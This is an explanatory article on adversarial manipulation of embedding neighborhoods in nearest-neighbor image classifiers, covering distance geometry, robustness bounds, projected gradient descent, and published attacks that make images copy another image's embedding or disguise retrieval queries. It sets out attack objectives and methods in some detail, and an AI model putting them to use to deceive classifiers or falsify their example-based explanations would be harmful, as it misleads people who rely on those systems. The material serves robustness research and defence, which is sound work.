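# Adversarial manipulation of embedding neighborhoods and retrieved neighbors

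## How a classifier retrieves neighbors and where an attacker can interfere

A nearest-neighbor classifier labels a new input by finding the labeled examples most similar to it. In modern versions, a trained neural network called the encoder turns each input into a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding, and the classifier measures the distance between embeddings. Because this method produces a short list of real examples, designers often show that list to users as the reason for the label. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) compares this practice to doctors citing case studies to support a treatment plan, and credits the idea of showing similar examples to Caruana and colleagues in 1999.

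Adversarial manipulation of embedding neighborhoods is deliberate interference with the list of neighbors a classifier retrieves. An attacker alters the input, the stored examples or the encoder so that the classifier retrieves different examples, which may or may not change the label.

### From image to label

Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024) built a simple system of this kind in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*. They computed embeddings for the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and stored each embedding with its label as a case. They used two encoders without further training: DinoV2, which learned from images without labels, and CLIP, which learned from images paired with text.

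Suppose a user submits a photograph of a fox as the query. The same encoder computes its embedding. The system measures the distance from that embedding to each stored one, sorts the stored cases by distance and keeps the closest k. With k = 5, the neighbors might be, in order, red fox, red fox, coyote, coyote and coyote. The neighbors then vote on the label. Under the simplest rule, each neighbor counts once, and coyote wins by three to two. Geirhos and colleagues propose a different rule, which gives the neighbor at rank i a weight of 1/(2 + i). The two foxes then total 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 0.58 and the three coyotes total 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 ≈ 0.51, so the label changes to red fox even though the user sees the same five pictures.

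Averaged over ImageNet, the voting rule matters less than this example suggests. With the largest DinoV2 encoder in the study, accuracy on validation images was 81.1% using only the nearest neighbor's label, 83.2% with equal votes, and 83.6% with rank-weighted votes. A linear classification layer on the same encoder reached 86.3%, so letting neighbors make the decision loses some accuracy.

The classifier picks the most frequent class among the k neighbors, as *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) defines it, or the class with the largest total weight if the votes are weighted. People tend to call this a majority vote, although the winning class doesn't need a majority. *LocaLeJEPA* (2026) points out that an ImageNet label can therefore be correct even when most of the neighbors belong to other classes. Because many different neighbor lists lead to the same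 label, an attacker can change some of the neighbors without changing the label.

### Euclidean and cosine distance

Two distances dominate. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two embeddings u and v:

d(u, v) = √( Σᵢ (uᵢ − vᵢ)² )

Cosine distance ignores the lengths of the vectors and compares their directions:

c(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

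Euclidean and cosine distance can give different nearest neighbors. For example, if a query is at (1, 0) and two stored cases are at A = (3, 0) and B = (1, 1), B is closer by Euclidean distance (1, versus 2 for A), but A is closer by cosine distance (0, versus about 0.29 for B). The cosine distance to A is 0 because A and the query have the same direction.

Euclidean and cosine distance give the same ranking whenever all the stored embeddings have the same length. This follows from the identity ‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 u · v. For a given query u, ‖u‖ is fixed, and if ‖v‖ is the same for every stored embedding v, only u · v varies, and both distances shrink as it grows. Many encoders scale every embedding to length 1, which makes the squared Euclidean distance exactly twice the cosine distance. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015), a face-recognition encoder built at Google,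 does this, so its squared distances run from 0 to 4. When the stored embeddings have equal length, an attacker who reorders the neighbors under one distance also reorders them under the other. The distances still differ in size, so a vote that weights neighbors by distance could come out differently.

### Three designs

Systems that display neighbors differ in whether those neighbors had anything to do with the label.

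In a *neighbor-voting classifier*, such as the one in the fox example, the retrieved neighbors determine the decision. Geirhos and colleagues remark that the neighbor set shows which stored samples contributed to a decision, which is true by construction for this design. Face recognition with FaceNet embeddings works the same way. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) extended the search from one embedding to every layer of the network.

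A *prototype network* replaces the large archive with a modest number of reference vectors, the prototypes. For each prototype j the network computes a similarity sⱼ to the input, multiplies it by a weight that ties the prototype to a class c, and adds up the products:

score(c) = Σⱼ w(c, j) · sⱼ

The class with the highest score becomes the label. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, note that a prototype may represent a whole input, such as a typical handwritten 1, or only part of an image. Here the similarities affect the label only through a weighted sum.

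With *post-hoc lookup*, the neighbors play no part in the decision. An ordinary classification layer computes the label from the network's internal activations. A separate routine then finds and displays the stored cases with the most similar activations. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) formalizes this arrangement as a prediction function and a separate set of examples with a distance. It proposes measuring how often inputs that share a nearest example also share a prediction, since the construction does not guarantee that they will.

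*Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) ties the lookup more closely to the label. The classification layer still determines the label before the search, but the method then multiplies each activation by the weight that connects it to the predicted class. The search therefore favors cases that the network assigns to the same class for similar reasons. In one example, a network misclassifies a handwritten 6 as a 1, and the retrieved neighbor is an image of a 1, which makes the mistake easy to understand.

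### How training arranges the space

An encoder trained for another purpose may place members of the same class far apart. Deep metric learning trains the encoder so that distance reflects similarity, which usually means belonging to the same class. Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, list face verification, phishing detection and image retrieval among its uses. It suits tasks where new classes appear after training, since each new class needs only a few stored examples.

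A widely used training objective is the triplet loss, which Schroff and colleagues used for FaceNet. Each triplet consists of an anchor image a, a positive p from the same class and a negative n from another class. Writing D for the squared Euclidean distance between embeddings and m for a chosen margin, the loss is:

loss = max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + m)

FaceNet used a margin of 0.2. Suppose D(a, p) = 0.5 and D(a, n) = 0.6. The positive is closer to the anchor than the negative is, but only by 0.1, so the loss is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1. Training adjusts the encoder's weights to move the positive closer to the anchor and the negative farther away. If the distances become 0.45 and 0.70, the sum inside the brackets is −0.05, so the loss is zero and the triplet no longer affects training.

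The loss for most triplets quickly reaches zero, so the choice of triplets matters. Schroff and colleagues looked for negatives close to the anchor, but found that choosing the closest ones early in training could make the encoder give every image the same embedding. They therefore preferred "semi-hard" negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive is but still inside the margin. The negative at 0.6 in the example is semi-hard.

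Other work varies the distance. Panum and colleagues use the unsquared distance, while *Octuplet Loss* (2022) considers cosine, Euclidean and squared Euclidean versions. Margins do not carry over between versions. For example, with unsquared distances, the first triplet above would have a loss of about 0.13.

All of these losses compare training images as they are. None contains a term that limits how far an embedding moves when someone changes the pixels a little, so an encoder can satisfy every training triplet and remain highly sensitive to small changes. (Adversarial training, which feeds the encoder perturbed images, tries to supply the missing constraint.)

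### Adversarial examples and how attackers compute them

The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes an adversarial example as a modified input that stays similar to the original, by some measure of distance, but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. The definition must be slightly broader for systems that show neighbors, because the attacker's target may be the neighbor list.

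The perturbation budget determines which changed inputs still count as similar to the original. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) express it as a set of allowed perturbations around each input. For images, this set usually limits how much each pixel value can change. With a budget of 8/255, each color value can rise or fall by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. This limit only approximates what people notice, and Mądry and colleagues call for more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity.

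Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the network's architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. NIST calls everything in between gray-box. This middle category is natural for neighbor systems, because an attacker may know the encoder but not the stored cases, or the reverse. For example, someone who downloads a public encoder such as DinoV2 can inspect all its weights without knowing which cases a particular hospital keeps.

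The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker chooses a quantity to increase, such as the classifier's error on the correct label, and then proceeds as follows.

1. Start from the original image plus a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient, which tells for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the chosen quantity.
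3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step in the favorable direction.
4. Pull any value that has left the budget back to its edge, and return to step 2 until the steps run out.

Mądry and colleagues write one round as xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sgn(∇L) ), where L is the quantity to increase, α is the step size, and Π pulls the result back into the budget. For example, a pixel with an original value of 100 and a budget of 8 might start at 103, move in steps of 2 to 105, 107 and 109, and then return to 108.

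To attack neighbors, the attacker optimizes a different quantity, the distance between embeddings, which varies smoothly as the pixels change. The neighbor list itself gives no usable gradient, because a tiny pixel change either leaves it unchanged or abruptly swaps a member. Panum and colleagues derive the gradient of the distance between two embeddings with respect to the pixels, which passes back through the encoder, and use a metric-learning loss in PGD. The attacker can also lower the distance to one chosen stored case. Panum and colleagues also formulate the attack as a search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label of the nearest reference item. The attacker can accept any wrong label (untargeted) or choose a specific one (targeted).

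PGD searches for harmful perturbations, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final error values clustered tightly, which suggests that more restarts would gain little. They acknowledge that isolated, much worse perturbations could still exist. Their experiments measured classification error on small images, so this finding may not extend to objectives built from neighbor distances.

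### Three places to act and three aims

An attacker can target the query, the stored cases or the encoder. These correspond roughly to what NIST calls control of testing data, training data and the model. The correspondence is loosest for stored cases, because poisoned training data normally does its damage through training. A system like that of Geirhos and colleagues accepts new cases without any training, so a planted case can appear in neighbor lists at once. If the same images train the encoder and fill the archive, one altered image can do harm in both ways. Attackers can also combine targets, as in a backdoor attack, where they tamper with the training data or the model in advance and then add a trigger pattern to the query to set off the planted behavior.

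An attacker may want to change the label, change the neighbor list, or change one while holding the other fixed. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, write the last aim as g(f, x′) ≠ g(f, x) while f(x′) ≈ f(x), where f is the model, g the explanation and x′ the altered input. When the explanation is the neighbor list, this is a label-preserving attack. Vadillo and colleagues also describe the reverse, in which the label is wrong but the explanation still looks right to a person, and a case in which both change so that the new explanation supports the wrong label.

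How easily an attacker can achieve these aims differs among the three designs. In a neighbor-voting classifier with equal votes, no change to the query can alter the label while the list stays the same, because the list determines the label. An attacker who can edit the stored labels, however, can change the vote even when the same pictures are retrieved. Changing the list while keeping the label is much easier, since replacing each fox with another fox is enough.

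In a prototype network, the displayed prototypes can also change without changing the prediction, because each class score is a weighted sum of similarities. If two prototypes of one class have equal weights, similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 add the same amount to that class's score as 0.2 and 0.9, but a different prototype is displayed first. With post-hoc lookup, an attacker can in principle change the neighbors while keeping the prediction, or change the prediction while keeping the neighbors, because the classification layer and the neighbor search respond differently to the same movement of the embedding.

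## How far an embedding must move before its neighbors or its label change

Altering a photograph moves its embedding, and the neighbor list depends only on where the embedding ends up. For a fixed archive, elementary geometry gives the exact distance the embedding must move before the list changes. The embedding often has to move much farther before its label changes. How much the pixels must change to move the embedding a given distance depends on the encoder.

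### The swap distance

Let z be the query's embedding, b a stored case on the neighbor list (an insider) and a a stored case that is not on it (an outsider). Now move the embedding by a vector δ. The outsider overtakes the insider once ‖z + δ − a‖ is smaller than ‖z + δ − b‖. Squaring both sides and canceling the common terms turns this condition into:

2 δ · (a − b) > ‖z − a‖² − ‖z − b‖²

The right side is fixed and positive. The left side depends only on how far δ goes in the direction from b to a, so sideways movement contributes nothing and the shortest route points straight along that direction. Its length is:

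s(a, b) = ( ‖z − a‖² − ‖z − b‖² ) / ( 2 ‖a − b‖ )

The points equally far from a and b form a plane, and s(a, b) is the distance from z to that plane. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses the same quantity to bound how far an input must move before its label changes.

The smallest s(a, b) over all insider-outsider pairs is exactly how far the embedding must move before the list changes. A shorter move crosses none of the planes, so every insider stays closer than every outsider. A move just past the nearest plane puts one outsider ahead of one insider, so the k closest cases change. With n stored cases there are k(n − k) such planes, one for each pair. For five neighbors from the 1.28 million ImageNet training images, that means checking about 6.4 million pairs. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) explain in *Robustness for Non-Parametric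 Classification* that the planes enclose a convex region belonging to one set of k neighbors.

These regions can be much longer in some directions than in others. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that when the stored cases densely cover a curved surface, the regions for k = 1 stretch out at right angles to it. An embedding can then move much farther off the surface than along it before its nearest neighbor changes.

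### A bound from two distances

A cruder estimate uses only the query's distances to its k-th and (k+1)-th nearest neighbors. By the triangle inequality, moving the query by r changes its distance to any stored case by at most r. The k nearest cases can get at most r farther away and the others at most r closer, so the gap between the two distances shrinks by at most 2r. The set of k nearest neighbors cannot change while r is less than half the original gap.

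The swap distance may be far larger than half the gap. For example, suppose the query is at (0, 0), an insider is at (1, 0) and an outsider is at distance 1.1, so the gap is 0.1. If the outsider is at (−1.1, 0), on the opposite side of the query, the swap distance is 0.05, half the gap. If it is at (1.1, 0), just behind the insider, the swap distance is 1.05, because the query must move past the insider before the outsider becomes closer.

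*Finite and Dynamic Stability Horizons for Nearest-Neighbor Future Structures* (Sumiya, 2026) proves a related bound for the case where the stored points move too. If every point moves by up to r, each distance can change by up to 2r and the gap by up to 4r, so the safe movement falls to a quarter of the gap. This bound suits attacks that modify the encoder, which may shift every embedding at once. Sumiya applied it to 1,755 five-neighbor lists of simulated fluid particles. The smallest gap was about 0.000004, so a guarantee covering all the lists allowed movements of only about 0.000001. A single near-tie sets that limit, so most of the lists may be far more stable.

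### Why the list changes before the label

When neighbors have equal votes and a fixed rule breaks ties, the list of neighbors determines the label. As the embedding moves, the label therefore cannot change until the list does. It may change much later, if the neighbors that join the list have the same class as those they replace.

In a one-dimensional example with k = 3, the query is at 0. Class A has stored cases at −0.9, −0.6, −0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.4, and class B has them at 2.3, 2.5 and 2.7. The nearest three are at 0.2, −0.3 and 0.5, and the fourth is at −0.6. The gap between the third and fourth distances is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the list of neighbors stays the same for any move shorter than half that, 0.05. The bound is exact here because −0.6 replaces 0.5 once the query moves left past their midpoint, −0.05.

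No move to the left ever changes the label, because only class A lies there. Moving right has the following effect:

| Query position | Three nearest cases | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | −0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | A 3, B 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.65 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | A 3, B 0 |
| 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 | A 3, B 0 |
| 0.95 to 1.55 | 0.8, 1.1, 1.4 | A 3, B 0 |
| 1.55 to 1.8 | 1.1, 1.4, 2.3 | A 2, B 1 |
| 1.8 to 2.05 | 1.4, 2.3, 2.5 | A 1, B 2 |

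Each boundary is the midpoint between the case that leaves and the case that enters. After the query moves 0.95, all three original neighbors have been replaced, but the vote is still unanimous for A. The label changes only after 1.8, which is 36 times the movement that first changes the list. That ratio depends on how the cases are arranged, and if the query were near the border between the classes, a single swap could change both the list and the label. With one more class A case at −0.52, the list would change after a movement of 0.01 instead of 0.05, but the label would still change only after 1.8. A larger archive can therefore make the explanation more fragile without making the label less stable.

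### Weighted votes and embeddings of equal length

Weighted votes are an exception to the rule that the list changes before the label. In the earlier fox example, the rank-weighted vote chose red fox, with foxes at ranks 1 and 2. If the second fox and the first coyote trade places, the foxes total 1/3 + 1/5 ≈ 0.53 and the coyotes 1/4 + 1/6 + 1/7 ≈ 0.56. The label becomes coyote, although the user sees the same five pictures with only two swapped. Finding the safe distance for a rank-weighted label therefore also requires checking the swap distances between pairs of pictures already in the list.

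If the weights vary continuously with distance, the label can change even when the neighbors stay in the same order, so swap distances alone cannot guarantee the label. Suppose each neighbor's vote counts as 1 divided by its distance, with an A case at −0.5, B cases at 1.0 and 1.1, and all other cases far away. With the query at 0, A wins by 2.00 to 1.91. After the query moves 0.05 to the right, B wins by 2.01 to 1.82, although the A case is still the nearest.

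Embeddings scaled to length 1 all lie on a sphere. The plane midway between two stored cases passes through the sphere's center, and the query must move along the sphere's surface to reach it. If the straight-line swap distance is s, the query must turn through an angle of arcsin(s). For s = 0.05 the difference is negligible, while for s = 0.5 the angle is 30 degrees and the path along the surface is about 0.52. The straight-line formula therefore still gives a lower bound, and the same pair swaps first. The half-gap bound holds for angles or for Euclidean distances between the scaled embeddings, but it is not guaranteed for cosine distance, which does not obey the triangle inequality.

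### The role of k

Using more neighbors gives an attacker more votes to overturn, but it may not make the label harder to change. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies this for two classes and Euclidean distance. It defines the robustness radius of an input as the distance to the closest point that receives a different label, and examines how this radius changes as the archive grows.

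If k stays fixed as the archive grows, the radius shrinks to zero wherever both classes occur with some probability. The proof uses many small, separate balls near the query, each containing at least k stored cases. In some of them, by chance, all k neighbors of the center will belong to the less likely class. If 10% of the cases in a region are coyotes and k = 3, the chance of three coyotes in one ball is 0.001, but the chance that this happens in at least one of 5,000 balls is over 99%. If the archive is large enough, that many balls fit into any neighborhood of the query, however small.

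A one-neighbor classifier can be fairly accurate on ordinary inputs and still have almost no robustness where the correct label is uncertain. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri cite a classical result that, as the training set grows, the classifier's accuracy approaches 1 − 2R(1 − R), where R is the error rate of the best possible classifier. With R = 0.1, accuracy approaches 82%, while the robustness radius in uncertain regions goes to zero.

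A nearest-neighbor classifier can remain robust if k grows with the archive. If k is at least on the order of √(d n log n), where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of stored cases, the average label in every relevant neighborhood settles close to its expected value. The classifier then becomes robust wherever the best possible classifier is. With 1.28 million stored cases and 1,000 dimensions, the expression comes to about 134,000, ignoring constants. ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class, and nobody could inspect a list of 134,000 neighbors. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri call such values too high for practical use and leave open whether a smaller k would be enough.

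The same paper proves that, even with a fixed k, neighbor classifiers are robust well inside regions where every case has the same label. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for a single neighbor. These results matter for deep metric learning, which is meant to create such regions.

A small change in an embedding can replace all of its retrieved neighbors, even if every stored case nearby has the same label. As the archive grows with k fixed, the k nearest neighbors of any point in a well-populated region get arbitrarily close to it, so two distinct points in that region eventually have no neighbors in common, even if they are only a small distance apart.

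Removing stored cases can make a label harder to change. Yang and colleagues delete the fewest cases needed to keep any two cases with different labels at least a chosen distance apart. On nine small two-class datasets, this increased the average movement needed to change a label set by the single nearest neighbor by a factor of 1.19 to 4.69. The method doesn't separate cases that share a label, so the list of neighbors can remain just as easy to change.

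### Computing the smallest movement that changes the label

An attacker needs only the nearest plane to find the first change in the list. Changing the label is harder even for k = 1, because the attacker must bring the query closer to some wrong-class case than to every correct-class case. Crossing one plane may only make another correct-class case the nearest neighbor.

Wang, Liu and colleagues find the exact minimum for k = 1. They search for the shortest δ that satisfies all the distance conditions for each wrong-class case, then take the shortest of these. Each search is a convex quadratic program, which computers can solve reliably in polynomial time. A handwritten digit from the MNIST test set would require about 54,000 programs, but quick checks left an average of only 2.5 to solve.

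Earlier attacks moved the input straight toward an example from another class, which can require a change arbitrarily larger than the minimum. Across 100 test digits, the exact minimum change needed to alter the label averaged 1.491 in Euclidean distance, compared with 1.755 for the best of ten straight-line attempts and 1.616 for an attack on a smooth approximation of the classifier. Using only these weaker attacks would have overstated the classifier's robustness.

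The same work gives a guaranteed lower bound that can be computed without solving an optimization problem. To make a particular wrong-class case the nearest, the query must cross the planes between that case and all the correct-class cases, so it must travel at least the largest of those swap distances. The bound is the smallest such value over all wrong-class cases. On MNIST it averaged 1.370, about 8% below the exact answer.

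For k = 3 and two classes, the attacker needs two wrong-class neighbors, so one correct-class case may remain on the list. The bound therefore takes the second-largest swap distance for each wrong-class case, and then the second smallest of those values. In the one-dimensional example, the values for the B cases at 2.3, 2.5 and 2.7 are 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9. The second smallest is 1.8, which is exactly where the label changes.

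With real images and more neighbors, the bounds are much looser. When Wang, Liu and colleagues classified MNIST zeros and eights, the true minimum distance for one neighbor was between 2.268 and 2.494. For nine neighbors, the guaranteed distance fell slightly to 2.183, while the best attack needed 3.786. Their attack was less effective with more neighbors, but these figures do not show whether the classifier was more robust.

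An exact search is impractical because the number of possible neighbor sets grows roughly as n to the power k. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, use gradients instead. Their attack selects a few nearby "guide" cases from a wrong class and from the correct class. It moves the input to bring the wrong-class guides closer than the current k-th neighbor and leave the correct-class guides farther away, while penalizing the size of the change. It regularly updates the guides and the distance threshold as the input moves.

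The gradient attack was compared with the attacks of Yang and colleagues on 2,000 stored images of threes and fives. For k = 1, the exact method found an average minimum distance of 2.475 in 30 hours, while the gradient attack found 2.748 in five minutes. For k = 5, the approximate version of Yang and colleagues' attack, which examines only 50 regions, found 3.247 in 44 hours. The gradient attack found a smaller distance, 3.091, again in five minutes. Since it overshot the true minimum by 11% at k = 1, its result for k = 5 could also be too high.

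More recent work has narrowed the gap between attacks and guarantees. *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives a method that searches outward from the input through neighboring regions until it finds one with a different label. *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors* (Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella, 2025) presents a method that decides exactly whether a given set of perturbations can change the label, and that certifies more inputs than earlier methods.

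### What carries over to learned embeddings

Most of these results concern classifiers that compare raw inputs, such as pixel values. For these classifiers, the attacker moves the query by changing the image itself, so the exact minimum movement measures robustness directly. Wang, Liu and colleagues let each pixel value change by up to 0.1 and found that a one-neighbor classifier on raw MNIST pixels had a worst-case error of 27%, while an attack raised the error of a small convolutional network to 82%. They caution that comparing raw pixels gives poor accuracy on more complex photographs, which is why practical systems use an encoder.

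The swap distance, the gap bound and the order in which the neighbor list and label change are facts about points in space, so they apply to embeddings without modification. They describe how far the embedding must move, but an attacker who controls only the pixels may be unable to move it in the required direction, or may be able to move it a long way with a tiny pixel change. To convert a safe embedding distance into a safe limit on pixel changes, we need a bound on how much the encoder can amplify those changes.

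The results on k can still apply in the embedding space if the encoder is fixed and the stored cases are independent samples, because their embeddings are then independent samples too. An encoder trained on the archived cases may cluster them more tightly than new inputs, which would violate the assumption that queries and stored cases follow the same distribution. The nearby point with a different label also may not be the embedding of any real image.

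The quadratic programs can find the smallest movement of an embedding that changes its label, but not the smallest change to the image. Sitawarin and Wagner point out that conditions that are linear in the embedding space are not linear in the pixels. Their attack instead follows the gradient back through the encoder, and they used it against classifiers that take neighbor votes on a network's internal activations. It may not find the smallest change.

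## Moving an input next to a chosen case and reordering what is retrieved

An attacker who can change only an image's pixels can often move its embedding next to a stored case of their choice. Experiments from 2016 to 2021 established this using convolutional networks such as AlexNet and ResNet-18. Larger encoders trained on far more images have since replaced these networks, so the experiments' figures are out of date. However, the attack objectives are simple and do not depend on the type of encoder.

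### Copying the embedding of another image

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, worked with pairs of photographs. The source is the picture a person will see, and the guide is the picture whose embedding the attacker wants to copy. If φₖ(I) stands for the activations that image I produces at layer k, the attack solves:

minimize ‖φₖ(I) − φₖ(guide)‖² subject to ‖I − source‖∞ < δ

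The second expression is the perturbation budget, which requires every pixel value to change by less than δ. The objective doesn't include a class label. Sabour and colleagues solved the problem with L-BFGS-B, an optimizer that keeps each variable within upper and lower limits, and mostly used δ = 10 on the scale from 0 to 255. They judged the distortion at this setting negligible and could not see the guide in any of the altered images.

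They mainly targeted FC7, a layer of 4,096 activations near the output of CaffeNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet. After the attack, an average of 32% of the original distance between source and guide remained with δ = 5, 12% with δ = 10, and 5% with δ = 25. Layers closer to the pixels were harder to match. At the second convolutional layer, 66% of the distance remained with δ = 10.

A short distance to the guide does not guarantee the same neighbors, because the surrounding region may be crowded. Sabour and colleagues therefore found the three nearest neighbors of each altered image, leaving out the guide itself, and compared them with the guide's three nearest neighbors. They did this for 100 random pairs on each of six networks, with δ = 10:

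| Network | Same three neighbors | At least two in common |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 71% | 95% |
| AlexNet | 72% | 97% |
| VGG CNN-S | 84% | 100% |
| GoogLeNet | 87% | 100% |
| AlexNet, trained on scenes | 91% | 100% |
| AlexNet, trained on scenes and objects | 85% | 100% |

In one illustration, an altered picture of a car still shows the car, but its activations are almost identical to those of a dog picture. A neighbor lookup would therefore explain it with pictures of dogs.

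The altered embeddings also looked ordinary. For each one, the researchers computed the average distance to its three nearest neighbors and ranked the result against those of all training images in the guide's class. The altered image's rank differed from the guide's by a median of 1 to 6 percentile points, depending on the network. Two other tests, one based on a local statistical model and one on the angles to nearby points, also found the altered images to be normal members of the neighborhood. A detector that flags queries with unusually distant neighbors would therefore be unlikely to catch these images.

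The predicted label usually changed along with the embedding. CaffeNet never gave an altered image the source's label, and it gave the guide's label in 95% of cases. The other networks gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

The attack did not work everywhere. For some handwritten digits and low-resolution photographs, Sabour and colleagues had to raise the limit on the perturbation until traces of the guide became visible. When they retrained CaffeNet to recognize photographic styles, attacks on FC7 often left the image's representation well short of the guide's.

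*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes a similar attack that can target any vector, whether or not it came from an image. An attacker who has obtained the stored embeddings can therefore target one without having the original image.

### Why small pixel changes add up

CaffeNet takes 154,587 pixel values as input, and each has a small effect on the embedding. For a small perturbation r of an image x, the encoder behaves approximately like a linear function:

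φ(x + r) ≈ φ(x) + J r

Here J is a table of slopes (the Jacobian matrix), which lists how fast each embedding coordinate changes as each pixel value changes. Suppose the attacker wants to move the embedding in the direction of a unit vector u. The movement in that direction is approximately Σⱼ gⱼ rⱼ, where g = Jᵀu gives the effect of each pixel value. With a budget of ε per value, the best choice is to raise every value whose gⱼ is positive by ε and lower every value whose gⱼ is negative by ε. All the contributions then have the same sign, and the total is:

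largest movement ≈ ε · Σⱼ |gⱼ|

For example, suppose that changing any one pixel value by one step on the 0–255 scale moves the embedding a millionth of a unit in the desired direction. If the attacker changes all 154,587 values by ten steps, each in the direction that helps, the embedding moves about 1.5. That is a large distance for embeddings of length 1, which are at most 2 apart. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the embedding only about 0.004 in that direction. The advantage of coordinated changes over random ones grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, and here it is nearly 400-fold.

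The same estimate gives the pixel budget needed to change the retrieved neighbors. To replace an insider with an outsider, the attacker sets u to the direction from the insider to the outsider and must move the embedding along u by the swap distance s. This requires a budget of roughly s / Σⱼ |gⱼ|.

This approximation holds only over short distances. Sabour and colleagues tested it by computing the perturbation from a linear approximation of the network at the source image. The resulting images closed at most 20% of the distance to the guide, while the full optimization could close half or more, even at the second convolutional layer. They concluded that linearity may not explain their attack. The linear account still explains why coordinated changes have a much larger effect than random ones. To move farther, an attacker has to recompute the gradient along the way, as projected gradient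 descent (PGD) does at every step.

Training may not cause the weakness either. When Sabour and colleagues gave CaffeNet random orthogonal weights, the attack on FC7 with δ = 10 left 12% of the distance, the same as for the trained network. With ordinary random weights, it left 26%. They suggest that the network's structure is partly responsible.

### Hiding the query behind another picture

Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019), in *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, used embedding matching to protect privacy. Suppose a user wants to know whether a private photograph appears in an online image index but does not want to upload it. The user takes an unrelated "carrier" picture, such as a flower, and alters it until its embedding matches that of the private target. The service then returns the results for the target without ever receiving it. The loss is:

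loss(x) = 1 − h(x) · h(target) + λ ‖x − carrier‖²

where h is the embedding scaled to length 1. The first part is the cosine distance to the target. The second part discourages changes to the carrier, and λ sets how strongly.

On a benchmark of Paris landmarks, AlexNet embeddings of the original and disguised queries both reached a mean average precision of 41.3. A score of 100 would mean that every relevant image ranked above every irrelevant one. Each disguise took about two seconds to compute on a 2016-era graphics processor.

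Most of these runs set λ to 0, so nothing limited the change to the carrier. The results still resembled the carrier because the optimization started there and found a nearby solution. In a version of the attack designed to work at several image sizes, raising λ from 0 to 10 lowered the average similarity to the target from 0.990 to 0.767. The reported distortions correspond to typical pixel changes of about 34 steps out of 255 with λ = 0 and about 7 with λ = 10. The near-perfect matches therefore needed larger changes than the 8/255 limit common in other work.

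An outside user rarely knows every setting of a search service, and Tolias and colleagues examined several kinds of ignorance. One concerns pooling. The convolutional part of an encoder produces a grid of activations for each of its channels, and a pooling step condenses each grid to a single number, for example its maximum or its sum. A disguise computed for one pooling method may fail with another. They compared three remedies:

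- Match the complete grids of activations, which guarantees a match under any pooling method. This took ten times as many optimization steps, and outlines of the private target could appear in the disguised picture.
- Match only the histogram of activations in each channel. This is enough for any pooling method that ignores position, and it did not reveal the target.
- Average the loss over several likely pooling methods.

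When the attack assumed one pooling method and the service used another, precision fell by up to 4.4 points. With any of the three remedies, the loss was at most 0.8 points.

Image size was a harder problem because services usually shrink an uploaded picture before computing its embedding, and shrinking can destroy the fine pattern that carries the attack. Tolias and colleagues optimized for several sizes at once and blurred the image slightly before each simulated shrinking, so that the attack relied on coarser patterns. With a ResNet-18 encoder and images reduced to 512 pixels, the histogram attack lost 20.7 of 49.7 points without blurring and 11.9 with it.

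The attack failed when the attacker did not know which network the search used. The researchers optimized a disguise against AlexNet and ResNet-18 together and then searched with VGG16, and precision on the Paris benchmark fell from 54.0 to 6.6.

### Aiming at a whole class

A single guide image may be a poor target because, if it is unusual for its class, its neighbors may belong to other classes. In *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2020) aimed at a set of images instead. They attacked systems that store each embedding as a hash code, a short string of bits that computers can compare quickly. The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of bits in which they differ.

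The point-to-set objective minimizes the average distance from the altered query's code to the codes of several images from the target class. Each bit contributes separately to the distance, so each bit of the ideal code takes the value that most of the target codes have. For example, if the target codes are 1100, 1010 and 1001, the bitwise majority is 1000, which differs from each of them by one bit, for a total distance of 3. Aiming at 1100 would give a total of 4, because it differs from each of the other two codes by two bits.

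Bai and colleagues call the majority code the anchor code and use PGD to move the query's code toward it. An abrupt bit flip provides no usable gradient, so the attack replaces it with a smooth curve that gradually becomes steeper. They computed each anchor code from nine images and limited the perturbation to 0.032 on normalized pixel values.

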